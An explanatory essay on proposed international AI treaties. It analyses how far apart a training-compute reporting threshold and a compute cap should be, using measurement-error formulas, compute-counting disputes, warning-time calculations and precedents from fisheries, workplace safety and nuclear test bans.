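# How wide the gap between an AI compute reporting tier and a compute cap should be

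## What a reporting tier and a compute cap are, and the gaps proposed so far

Several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Some of these drafts set two thresholds. Developers must declare training runs above the lower threshold, where the reporting tier begins, to an authority, and in some versions must also wait for permission and accept monitoring. Runs above the higher threshold, the compute cap, are banned. The gap between the two affects how early the authority learns that a developer is approaching the cap, how much measurement error the agreement can tolerate, and how many people have to file reports. The researchers mostly explain where they set each threshold and say very little about the size of the gap.

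### Training compute, and why agreements limit it

An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, and training uses arithmetic to adjust those numbers repeatedly until the model performs well. A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one step of that arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it, under whatever counting rule an agreement sets. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120B, both openly released in 2025.

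Chip speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), relates to training compute as speed relates to distance. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at full use, and drafters often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents". Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need 7.3 days to do 10^22 FLOP and two years to do 10^24. They assume the chips use a fast 8-bit number format and reach half their theoretical peak speed.

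The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of AI far beyond human ability, has drafted an example international agreement that would limit training compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, by Scher and colleagues, concedes that the limits would ideally apply to what AI systems can do, which is what worries most people who want such an agreement. But nobody can tell what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then a dangerous model may exist. A developer can estimate training compute before the run starts, and outsiders can check it because training requires large numbers of expensive chips that inspectors can find and monitor.

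The alternatives to compute thresholds also have problems. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue that tests for dangerous capabilities miss the failures nobody thought to test for. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, report that other candidate measures, such as a model's architecture or the quality of its training data, are hard to quantify. They describe a compute threshold as a first filter for picking out the models that deserve a closer look.

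A compute threshold is an imprecise filter. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, a book that argues against building AI that matches or exceeds people across the board, calls compute "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk". Better data or algorithms can make a small run outperform a large one. Training a finished model further, or using more compute when it answers a question, can also raise its abilities by amounts that researchers cannot yet predict well. The rules for counting FLOP are also unsettled, so two people counting in good faith could reach different totals for the same run.

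### What each line asks of a developer

A compute cap is the amount of training compute above which an agreement prohibits a run. A reporting tier is a lower amount, above which someone must declare the run. Scher and colleagues attach the most detailed duties to these two thresholds. They imagine a coalition led by the United States and China, with a technical staff called the Coalition Technical Body. Their reporting tier, the Monitored Threshold, is 10^22 FLOP, and their cap, the Strict Threshold, is 10^24 FLOP.

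A developer can train a model with 10^21 FLOP without reporting the run, seeking approval or facing oversight.

Before a developer starts a run of 10^23 FLOP, the developer's government must report it to the Technical Body, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Inspectors representing the US and China then come to the facility and check that the code uses only techniques from an approved list. Both must agree in writing before training begins, and either can refuse or ask for changes. During training, the Technical Body can watch the run, ask for copies of the partly trained model, and order a pause if it sees worrying behaviour. The developer may make small changes only if the Technical Body approved them in advance.

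A run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP is illegal anywhere in the coalition unless the Technical Body grants an exception, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars. The US or China can veto an exception.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an earlier version of the same text. It sets the same thresholds but has a less strict rule for runs between them. If the authority does not answer a report within 30 days, the developer may treat the silence as approval, though the authority can extend the period. The later text instead makes the reporting tier a licensing requirement, under which no run can proceed until two governments approve it.

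Other drafters ask for less. Under Aguirre's scheme, developers would report the total FLOP of models above the lower line, at first through quarterly good-faith estimates and later with cryptographic proof. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would require developers above the lower line to show that they follow suitable safeguards, such as information security, risk assessments and outside audits. A "reporting tier" can therefore mean anything from filing a number to hosting foreign inspectors, so the same gap between the lines can be a much heavier burden under one agreement than under another.

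### The gap as a ratio

Write C for the cap and R for the reporting tier. The gap, g, is the first divided by the second:

g = C / R

With a cap of 10^24 and a reporting tier of 10^22, g is 100. The range between the two thresholds is the declaration band. Runs in this band are lawful if someone declares them and, under a licensing rule, if the authority also agrees.

A ratio describes the gap between a reporting tier and a cap much better than a difference does, because compute ranges over many powers of ten. With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and a reporting tier of 10^22 FLOP, the difference is 0.99 × 10^24 FLOP and the ratio is 100. If the tier is lowered to 10^20 FLOP, developers must declare runs a hundred times smaller than before. The difference rises by only about 1%, to 0.9999 × 10^24 FLOP, while the ratio rises to 10,000.

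If a FLOP costs the same at every scale, a run at the cap costs g times as much as a run at the reporting tier and takes g times as long on the same chips. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs around a million dollars. At the same cost per FLOP, a run of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $10,000, which a university group or a keen amateur with savings could afford.

The problems that use up a gap are also multiplicative. A compute count may be wrong by a factor of two, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by some factor each year. It is often easier to measure the gap in doublings, with a gap of 100 being about 6.6, and subtract the number that each problem uses up.

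### The proposals so far

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for agreements and for ways to verify them, and finds that four specify compute thresholds. Three of those four have both a reporting tier and a cap: the drafts by Scher and colleagues and by Aguirre, and the 2025 edition of *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and co-authors. *A Narrow Path* would channel all frontier development through a single international body. The table adds a 2023 treaty draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil. The gap column is calculated as C divided by R.

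| Proposal | Reporting tier, R (FLOP) | Cap, C (FLOP) | Gap, g | Chip-speed limits (lower; upper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, 2023 | 10^21 | 10^24 | 1,000 | none |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | 10^22 | 10^24 | 100 | 16 H100-equivalents; none |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 100 | 10^18 FLOP/s; 10^20 FLOP/s |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2025 | 10^25 | 10^27 | 100 | 10^17 FLOP/s; 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025 | none | 10^25 | undefined | none listed |

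Every 2025 proposal with both a reporting tier and a cap sets the cap at exactly 100 times the tier. This is odd, because the drafters agree on little else, and their caps differ by a factor of 1,000. Scher and colleagues' whole declaration band lies below Aguirre's reporting tier, so a training run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP would be five times over the legal limit under Scher and colleagues' proposal but too small to reach the training-compute reporting line under Aguirre's. Given how much they disagree about where danger begins, the drafters probably each chose a line they cared about and set the other two powers of ten away. A round number is a reasonable way to start a negotiation, but it is weak evidence that 100 is the right gap.

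The chip-speed limits look like extra support, since the two proposals that have an upper and a lower speed limit separate them by 100 as well. They add little. A cluster at Aguirre's lower speed limit takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to do 10^25 FLOP at full use, and a cluster at the upper limit takes the same 116 days to do 10^27. In *A Narrow Path* both pairs give 10^8 seconds, a little over three years. Whoever fixes that duration and one gap has fixed the other gap too. (Aguirre's upper speed limit, moreover, applies to models in use, so it would not directly slow a training run.)

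Older drafts vary more. Miotti's gap of 1,000 comes from a lower reporting tier, since the cap matches the one Scher and colleagues chose two years later. Scholefield and colleagues describe another draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, with thresholds at 10^23 and 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, a ratio of 250. Only a joint international laboratory may develop models above the lower threshold, so an ordinary developer faces a cap at 10^23 FLOP and has no declaration band. The ratio is therefore not a gap in the sense used here.

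The 2025 proposals use a ratio of 10 in some places as well as 100. Scher and colleagues set a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that already existed when the agreement began. Such training must be reported from 10^22 FLOP, like any other training run, so the gap is 10. Aguirre would let developers escape the strictest form of legal liability if their models stayed at least ten times below the caps, which for total training compute means 10^26 FLOP or less. This limit lies between the declaration threshold and the cap. Neither text explains why a factor of 10 is enough for these purposes when the main thresholds are a factor of 100 apart.

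The table includes Al Ramiah and colleagues because Koopmanschap and Barten credit them with a cap of 10^25 FLOP. Al Ramiah and colleagues are vaguer themselves. They give 10^25 as an example of a ceiling cited in regulatory proposals and say that crossing it would "trigger higher scrutiny", which sounds more like a reporting tier. But they also argue for a system that stops training above a threshold, and Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers, so the later reading is somewhat credible. Under that reading, the agreement has a cap but no reporting tier, and the authority would have to learn of an approaching violation from other sources, such as registers of chips and their buyers.

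Existing law sets reporting thresholds but does not cap training compute. The EU AI Act places extra duties, including notification, on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

### The reasons behind the numbers

Scher and colleagues defend each of their thresholds separately. They set the reporting tier at 10^22 FLOP so that hobbyists and other ordinary users would not cross it by accident. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to run continuously for a week to reach it, and that is hard to do without noticing. Models of that size have also looked harmless so far.

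The MIRI team argues for their cap because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a dangerously capable system. They compare the situation to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard. So they put the cap a little below the training compute of models such as DeepSeek-R1, which they do not consider dangerous in the relevant sense. They also wanted a margin for improvements in algorithms during the one or two years they expected to pass before any agreement took effect. They call their numbers best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

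The ratio of 100 results from these two choices and was not derived independently. Protecting hobbyists does limit the gap, because it requires a reporting tier of at least 10^22. With the cap fixed at 10^24, the gap can then be at most 100. That argument doesn't rule out a gap of 10.

Another part of MIRI's explanation suggests a reason for the gap's width. MIRI describes the two thresholds as gambles. The cap is a bet that 10^24 FLOP is too little to build a superintelligence with the methods known when the agreement begins. The reporting tier is a bet that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with methods developed illegally afterwards. This second bet is needed because the draft restricts AI research, but inspectors would see a forbidden technique only in runs large enough to report. If the first bet holds, the second also holds as long as secret research has not made training more than 100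 times as efficient. MIRI does not draw this inference, but it is the closest thing in any of these proposals to a reason for a particular ratio.

The 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters gives another partial reason. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under that limit could pass the reporting tier in a week without anyone knowing. The same cluster would need two years to reach the cap, which Scher and colleagues call "somewhat impractical". Small hidden clusters would struggle to reach the cap mainly because it is large compared with what 16 chips can do, and this would still be true if the reporting tier were ten times higher.

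Aguirre's reporting tier of 10^25 FLOP corresponds to several months of work by a cluster of about 1,000 H100s, roughly the size that reaches the lower speed limit. The cap of 10^27 FLOP was larger than the training compute of any system at the time of writing, and Aguirre allows that a higher or lower cap might prove justified as people learn how capability grows with compute. Aguirre does not argue for the distance between the two. Miotti's draft describes both of its thresholds as imperfect proxies that states should review every year, and gives no reason for either number. Koopmanschap and Barten list the figures from *A Narrow Path* without the reasoning.

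### What a wider or narrower gap buys

Suppose negotiators have agreed on a cap of 10^24 FLOP and still have to set the reporting tier. A tenfold gap would put the tier at 10^23 FLOP. By MIRI's cost figure, developers would report runs that cost about $100,000 or more, and the authority would have few reports to review. But a developer who understated a run by a factor of ten could reach the cap without filing a report, and one that was growing quickly might file its first report shortly before it could exceed the cap.

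A gap of 1,000 puts the reporting tier at 10^21, as in Miotti's draft. The authority would learn about developers much earlier in their growth, and a tenfold undercount would still leave a factor of 100 between a run and the cap. This gap would also create more paperwork, because runs at that tier cost about $1,000 and 16 H100s could finish one in under 18 hours. If every such run needed two inspectors on site and a written approval, as Scher and colleagues would require, the authority could spend most of its time overseeing students' runs.

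## Finding the smallest gap that measurement error allows

Nobody counts training compute exactly, so a reporting tier just below the cap would be nearly useless. A developer could train a model at the cap, undercount slightly, and honestly conclude that there was nothing to report. The part of the gap that prevents this, called the guard band, has to be wide enough that a run actually at the cap will almost certainly measure above the reporting tier. A factor of about 2 is enough when developers count their own runs. When outsiders estimate compute from limited public information, the factor needed can reach about 30, which is still well below the 100 used in recent drafts.

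### The guard band formula

Errors in compute counts are multiplicative. If a developer assumes that its chips ran at 40% of their top speed when they actually ran at 20%, its total will be twice the true figure, whatever the size of the run. Taking logarithms makes these errors additive, and so easier to handle.

Let T be a run's true compute and M the measured figure. Suppose that ln(M/T) follows a bell curve with standard deviation s, centred on zero so that M is as likely to be too high by a given factor as too low by the same factor.

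For a run exactly at the cap, T equals C. The run escapes the reporting tier if M is less than R, which happens when M/T is less than 1/g. Five per cent of a bell curve lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below its centre. So the chance of an escape is at most 5% if ln g is at least 1.645 s, or in other words if

g ≥ exp(1.645 s)

The multiplier is 1.645, rather than the more familiar 1.96, because only undercounts let a run escape.

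People usually describe an error as a factor, for example by saying that 95% of estimates fall within a factor k of the truth. That range covers 1.96 standard deviations on each side, so s = ln(k)/1.96 and the smallest gap is k^0.84. The table gives this gap for three values of k.

| 95% of estimates fall within a factor of | s | Smallest gap, 95% confidence | Smallest gap, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
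| 2 | 0.35 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.17 | 6.9 | 15 |

With a cap of 10^24 FLOP and errors within a factor of 3, the reporting tier could be as high as 4 × 10^23.

A 95% standard is fairly lax, since one in twenty runs at the cap would still go unreported. Negotiators who think a single illegal model could be catastrophic should probably use the 99% column, which replaces 1.645 with 2.326. Pushing the formula much further would be a mistake, because lost logs and forgotten training phases probably make very large errors more common than a bell curve implies.

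### How well developers can count their own runs

The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, describes two ways to count. The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

compute = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, H is their peak speed, and U is utilisation, the share of peak speed that they actually reached. The other method starts from the model:

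compute ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, in the training data. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), the 6 comes from the operations each parameter requires per token, about two when the model processes the text and about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter.

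The Commission applies the second formula to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. For another model, it uses the hardware method, combining the developer's reported 370,000 hours of H100 time with an assumed utilisation of 50% to get 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. According to Erben and colleagues, utilisation in language model training usually lies between 20% and 60%, which would give between 2.6 × 10^23 and 7.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The developer can look up the actual utilisation in its own logs.

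The parameter method usually leaves out only a small share of operations. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the simple formula, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 they got from a detailed count. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, P should include only the active ones.

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail, and the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They also cite an earlier finding that the methods differ by at most a factor of two. These figures don't fit together very well, since one standard deviation above the average is 2.08, which is more than two.

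An average difference of 1.4 gives a rough guard band if we assume that both methods have independent errors of the same size and that 1.4 is the typical ratio between them. Then s is about 0.30 for each method, and the smallest gap at 95% confidence is 1.6. Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both counts and use their geometric mean (the square root of their product). On the same assumptions, this lowers s to 0.21 and the gap to 1.4. But comparing the methods only reveals errors that they do not share, so it would miss a phase of training that a developer left out of both counts.

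The Commission allows slightly less error than this. A developer may use any method as long as, in its best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The margin exists partly because developers often have to estimate before training has finished. At worst, a developer could report 10^24 FLOP for a run of 1.3 × 10^24, so a gap of 1.3 would cover the whole margin. The guidelines don't say how likely an estimate is to fall within the 30% margin, so this calculation treats it as a hard limit.

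The gap depends on how such a margin is worded. If the Commission had allowed an error of 30% of the *true* figure, a developer could report 0.7 × 10^24 for a run of 10^24, and the gap would have to be 1.43.

### How well outsiders can count them

An authority will also want to estimate the compute used in runs that nobody declared, and it will have much less evidence for these. Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI models and often has to estimate their training compute from incomplete information. Its guide to this work, *Estimation*, gives each entry one of three confidence labels. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of 31.

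These are 90% intervals, so 5% of cases should lie beyond each end. The guard band at 95% confidence therefore equals the stated factor, and the three labels need gaps of 3x, 10x and 31x. At 99% confidence, they need gaps of 4.7x, 26x and 128x. These gaps may be a little too wide for compute, because Epoch AI bases each label on whichever of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size is least certain.

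An estimate can still be classed as "Confident" if the utilisation of a large run, typically 30% to 50%, has to be guessed, but it can lose that rating if the number precision is unknown. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on a single chip, but its developers did not report the number format, and Epoch AI calculates that the choice of format could change the compute total by a factor of 4. The "Speculative" class includes OpenAI's GPT-4, for which Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

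Number precision affects estimates of training compute, even though the Commission and Epoch AI both count every operation equally regardless of precision. Chips do roughly twice as many operations per second when the numbers have half as many bits. An outsider who assumes 16-bit training when the developer used 8-bit will therefore get about half the true total, and undercounting is more dangerous than overcounting.

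Developers have the duty to report and can use their own records, so for those acting in good faith, the guard band only needs to allow for the developer's measurement error, which is smaller than an outsider's. Allowing for the outsider's error could help with enforcement. If the tier is close to the cap and an inspector estimates an undeclared run at a tenth of the cap, the developer can reply that runs of that size need no declaration. With a lower tier, the missing declaration is itself grounds for an investigation. But an agreement could let inspectors ask questions about runs at a tenth of the cap without requiring every developer with runs of that size to report them, which seems less burdensome.

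Better records would shrink the outsider's error too. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators obtain data from cloud companies, which already log their customers' chip use for billing. Those logs give an upper limit on the size of a customer's training run, though a customer could split the work between several companies.

### When several errors combine

An outsider's estimate usually contains several separate guesses. If they are independent, they partly cancel, because it is unlikely that all of them will be too low at once. The standard deviations combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

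s = √(s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …)

Suppose an inspector can estimate the number of chips to within a factor of 1.5, the length of the run to within 1.5, the utilisation to within 1.7 and the effect of number format to within 2, each with 95% confidence. These inputs are invented for illustration, and a bell curve is a crude description of the error in number format, because a guess is either right or wrong by a fixed factor. Multiplying the four factors gives 7.7, which would need a gap of 5.5. The formula gives a combined factor of 2.8 and a gap of 2.4.

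The combined error depends mostly on the largest single error. If the inspector knew the number format for certain, the combined factor would fall from 2.8 to 2.2, whereas knowing the exact number of chips would only lower it to 2.6.

None of this works if the errors have a common cause. If every developer leaves out the same thing, all the counts are too low, and more measurements won't help.

### Disputes about what counts

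The biggest discrepancies come from disagreements about which operations belong in the total. Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from the results of its own attempts, is the most extreme case. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Erben and colleagues estimate that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only 10^11. Someone who counted just the training step would get a total about 540 times too small. If a language model trained in those proportions used 10^24 FLOP, the same method would count only about 1.9 × 10^21, which is below even a reporting tier of 10^22.

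Erben and colleagues would count the self-play. So, it seems, would the Commission, whose general rule is to include all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They agree about discarded runs as well, and leave out failed experiments that only taught the researchers something. (An outsider counting chip-hours may not be able to separate those experiments from the final run, and would overcount.)

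The Commission disagrees with Erben and colleagues about synthetic data, which is training material that another AI model has generated. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, all 100 count. Erben and colleagues prefer to leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, although they acknowledge that the EU AI Act mentions generating such data as part of training. The difference can be large. Suppose that the model generating the samples is the same size as the one in training, that all samples are equally long, and that the developer trains on each of the chosen ten once. If generating a sample takes 2 units of compute, training on it takes 6. Generation then uses 100 × 2 = 200 units and training uses 10 × 6 = 60. The Commission's total is 260 units, over four times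 the 60 for training alone.

Another disagreement is over how to count the compute of models made by combining existing ones. Erben and colleagues consider ten models of 10^25 FLOP each, combined into one. They would count only the largest component, for a total of 10^25 FLOP, and they admit that developers might exploit this to hide compute. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to train all the combined models, which gives 10^26 FLOP.

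Very low-precision arithmetic could also cause a dispute. BitNet, an experimental design, replaces most multiplications with much simpler operations on 1-bit numbers. Based on BitNet's energy savings, Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the parameter formula might fall to 0.16 for such models, which would reduce the counted compute by a factor of about 38.

One could try to absorb these disputes by widening the gap. If developers' counts are too low by a shared factor b, the formula becomes

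g ≥ b × exp(1.645 s)

This is fine when b is small. For instance, Erben and colleagues would let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together use less than 20% of the total compute. If a developer left all of them out, its true total could be up to 1.25 times the counted one. Multiplying 1.25 by the guard band of 1.6 gives a gap of 2.

Widening the gap doesn't resolve large disputes over what counts as training compute, because developers use the same counting rule for the cap as for the reporting tier. If the rule omits self-play, a developer can report a run in full, stay under the cap as counted, and still use 540 times as much compute as the negotiators had in mind. Lowering the reporting tier doesn't change how much compute the cap allows. Negotiators have to settle the definition of training compute first, and then set a gap for the errors that remain.

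### Limits that regulators already set this way

Fisheries scientists use exactly this formula. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) advises governments on how many fish their fleets can safely catch. For a well-studied stock it identifies a level, Blim, below which there is a high risk that too few young fish will join the population. Nobody can count the fish exactly either, so ICES's *Advice on fishing opportunities* (2022) adds a safety margin for uncertain estimates, which gives a higher level called Bpa. Magnusson, in *Bpa from Blim*, the documentation for a piece of fisheries software, takes the definition from ICES's technical guidelines of 2017:

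Bpa = Blim × exp(1.645 σ)

Here σ is the standard error of the logarithm of the estimated spawning stock. If the estimate is above Bpa, scientists can be at least 95% sure that the true stock is above Blim. The same reasoning applies to a compute cap, except that the margin goes below the cap, because a cap is a maximum and Blim is a minimum. A σ of 0.2 gives a margin of a factor of 1.4, and a σ of 0.4 gives a factor of 1.9.

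The comparison supports the formula for little beyond honest error. ICES's margin covers uncertainty in the estimate of a fish stock, whereas a developer who wants to avoid inspection can choose how far to undercount its compute.

Workplace safety offers a less tidy precedent. In the 1970s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) proposed new rules for about 400 chemicals that already had legal exposure limits. The rules added an "action level" at half the limit, a twofold gap. *Exposure Measurement Action Level and Occupational Environmental Variability* (Leidel, Busch and Crouse, 1975) explains the choice. An employer who found a worker's exposure between the action level and the limit would have to measure it again at least every two months. The employer could stop after two readings below the action level, taken at least a week apart.

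Measurement error can't explain the factor of 2. For exposures between the action level and the limit, the rules required methods that were accurate to within 35% for 95% of readings. At that accuracy, an exposure right at the limit would give a reading below 71% of the limit only 5% of the time, so a gap of 1.4 would have been enough to allow for measurement error. Leidel and colleagues say that this error made only a "very minor contribution" to the risk they were calculating. They worried mainly about exposure changing from day to day. A worker's exposure might be well under the limit on Monday, when it is measured, and well over it on Thursday. They wanted employers to be confident that very few of the unmeasured days would exceed the limit. A later paper, *Environmental versus analytical variability in exposure measurements*, also finds that variation in the workplace matters far more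 than error in the method, and criticises OSHA for concentrating on method error when it judges compliance.

Arms control is a closer parallel, because each side suspected the other of cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, banned underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. For years the two governments could only estimate the size of each other's tests from distant seismic readings, and American officials put the error at about a factor of two. Part of the problem was a shared bias. Formulas based on Nevada tests made Soviet explosions look too big, because the rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan absorbed less seismic energy. The Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations based partly on such estimates. In 1988 each side measured a test at the other's site, which helped correct the formulas.

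A protocol agreed in 1990 then added two lower thresholds. Each side could send inspectors to any test the other planned above 35 kilotons, and could measure the yield on site if the plan was above 50. The cap was 4.3 times the first threshold and 3 times the second. If 95% of seismic estimates were within a factor of two, the guard band formula would give a gap of only 1.8. The wider gaps are understandable, because the right to inspect depended on the yield the tester planned, and a bomb can exceed its planned yield or a government can lie about the plan.

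### How much of a gap error can justify

Measurement error alone would require a gap of 100 at 95% confidence only if s were 2.8, meaning that 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 240 of the truth. No developer's records are that inaccurate. Even the "Speculative" estimates in Epoch AI's database need a gap of only 31 at 95% confidence, though they need more than 100 at 99%.

A fair allowance for honest developers is a factor of between 2 and 5. The lower figure, worked out above, covers the usual disagreement between counting methods and the omission of minor operations. The upper figure comes from assuming errors within a factor of 3, requiring 99% confidence and making the same allowance for omissions (3.7 × 1.25 = 4.6).

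Deliberate undercounting justifies a somewhat wider gap. Erben and colleagues would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold between a developer's two counts as evidence of non-compliance. With a gap of 10, a developer at the cap would have to understate its compute more than tenfold to stay below the reporting tier. If it falsified only one count, the mismatch would exceed that threshold. A developer that falsified both counts consistently would pass this test at any gap, so the authority would need independent evidence, such as records of chips or electricity.

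So measurement error justifies a gap of up to 5, and fear of cheating might raise that to 10. A gap of 100 needs another justification, and MIRI does not cite counting error when explaining either of its thresholds. The workplace rule suggests one, since most of its margin covers changes in conditions between measurements. Similarly, a developer's next training run may be far larger than the last one it reported, and the authority needs time to act before that run reaches the cap.

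## Working out how much warning a gap gives

The time an authority has to act between receiving a report and the developer reaching the cap depends on whether the developer gets there in a single training run or through increasingly large runs over several years. Within a single run, a tenfold gap gives 90% of the maximum possible warning, and a wider gap adds very little. Over successive runs, a tenfold gap gives about 1.4 years of warning at the current rate of growth, and a 100-fold gap gives about 2.9 years.

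### Warning within a single run

Suppose a developer files its report at the moment a run passes the reporting tier, and lets the run continue. The time left before the run reaches the cap is

warning time = (C − R) / v

where v is the cluster's actual speed: the number of chips times their peak speed times their utilisation. Since R = C/g, this is the same as

warning time = (C / v) × (1 − 1/g)

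The cluster takes C/v to reach the cap, starting from zero compute. The gap determines only what share of that time is left when the report arrives.

At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, so they would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days, to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP. The table gives the warning time for this cluster, and for one a hundred times larger under caps of 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP.

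| Gap | Share of the run left | 1,000 H100s, cap 10^24 | 100,000 H100s, cap 10^24 | 100,000 H100s, cap 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 14.5 days | 3.5 hours | 145 days |
| 10 | 90% | 26.0 days | 6.2 hours | 260 days |
| 100 | 99% | 28.6 days | 6.9 hours | 286 days |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 28.9 days | 6.9 hours | 289 days |

On the smaller cluster, widening the gap from 2x to 10x adds more than 11 days of warning, and widening it from 10x to 100x adds another 2.6 days. Lowering the reporting tier from there to zero would add only seven more hours.

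The number of chips matters far more. With 100,000 H100s and a cap of 10^24, the whole run takes about seven hours, so a run reported to the authority in the evening could be finished by morning. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, lists a data centre in Memphis with the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. A run using the whole site at 40% utilisation would pass a tier of 10^22 after 17 seconds and a cap of 10^24 after 28 minutes, although a run that small probably wouldn't spread efficiently over so many chips.

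A cap of 10^27 allows more time. Even the Memphis site would need 19 days to reach it, and a tenfold gap would give the authority 17 days' warning.

### What the authority has to do in that time

The authority has to read the report, question the developer, inspect the site and, if something is wrong, order a halt. If this work takes A days and the whole run takes D days, the gap must be at least

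g ≥ D / (D − A)

If A is as long as D or longer, no gap is wide enough.

A review might, for example, take 17 days: a week to read the code and data, a week for questions and answers, two days for an inspection, and one day to agree on a halt and deliver the order. For the 29-day run on 1,000 H100s, the smallest gap that leaves 17 days is a factor of 2.4. With more than about 1,700 H100s, the run reaches the cap in under 17 days, so lowering the tier can't give enough warning.

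Those 17 days are a guess, and possibly an optimistic one. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, the AI company Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on its risk reports within 30 days. That is slightly longer than the entire run on 1,000 H100s. Inspectors also need time to travel. Scher and colleagues suggest that they should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from at least one international airport, but a cluster of 100,000 H100s could exceed the paper's proposed cap before inspectors arrived.

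### Notice before the run, and limits on speed

Requiring notice before training starts avoids the problem of fast clusters. If the developer must report L days in advance, the warning time becomes L + C/v, which doesn't depend on the gap. For example, 30 days' notice of a seven-hour run gives 30 days and seven hours of warning. The reporting tier still determines which runs need notice, but lowering it no longer gives earlier warning of any particular run.

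Scher and colleagues go further by requiring written approval, so a declared run can't start until the authority has finished its work. That is enough for an honest developer whose run matches its description. But a developer could declare a run of 10^23 FLOP and then keep going. From that point, 1,000 H100s would take 26 days to reach a cap of 10^24, and 100,000 would take about six hours. So monitoring has to continue after approval. The draft provides for continuous checks at declared data centres, which might include resident inspectors, cameras, power measurements and chips that the coalition can disable remotely.

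A developer might also plan a run just below the tier, give no notice, and then decide to continue past it. The simplest remedy is to make the developer stop at the tier until it has approval. Under a similar rule from Scher and colleagues, a government that discovers an unauthorised run above the thresholds must report and halt it, and only the Coalition Technical Body can let it resume.

The other way to gain time is to limit how fast anyone can train. To guarantee a warning time of A seconds, the cluster's speed must not exceed (C − R)/A. For 30 days and a cap of 10^24, this allows about 870 H100s at 40% utilisation if the gap is 10, and about 955 if the gap is 100. Lowering the reporting tier tenfold therefore raises the largest permissible cluster by only about 10%. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure utilisation, so it would be safer to assume 60% utilisation,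 which lowers the limits to about 580 and 640 chips.

*A Narrow Path* relies heavily on speed limits. The fastest cluster it allows would need just over three years to reach its cap of 10^27, so a tenfold gap would give almost as much warning as its actual hundredfold gap.

An authority could also slow training by restricting communication between chips. Scher (2025) explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, that chips training a model together must constantly exchange updates, whereas chips that only answer users' questions need to share very little. Slow connections between small groups of chips would therefore hamper large training runs without affecting most ordinary use. Scher gives a group of 64 chips as an example. If the restriction confined training to 64 H100s at 40% utilisation, reaching 10^24 FLOP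 would take about 450 days. Scher calls the idea early-stage research and questions whether it would still work if training across distant sites improved.

### The 16-chip limit

Notice requirements and speed limits work only where the authority knows about the chips. Scher and colleagues would require every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A cluster of 16 H100s or fewer could stay where it was without being monitored.

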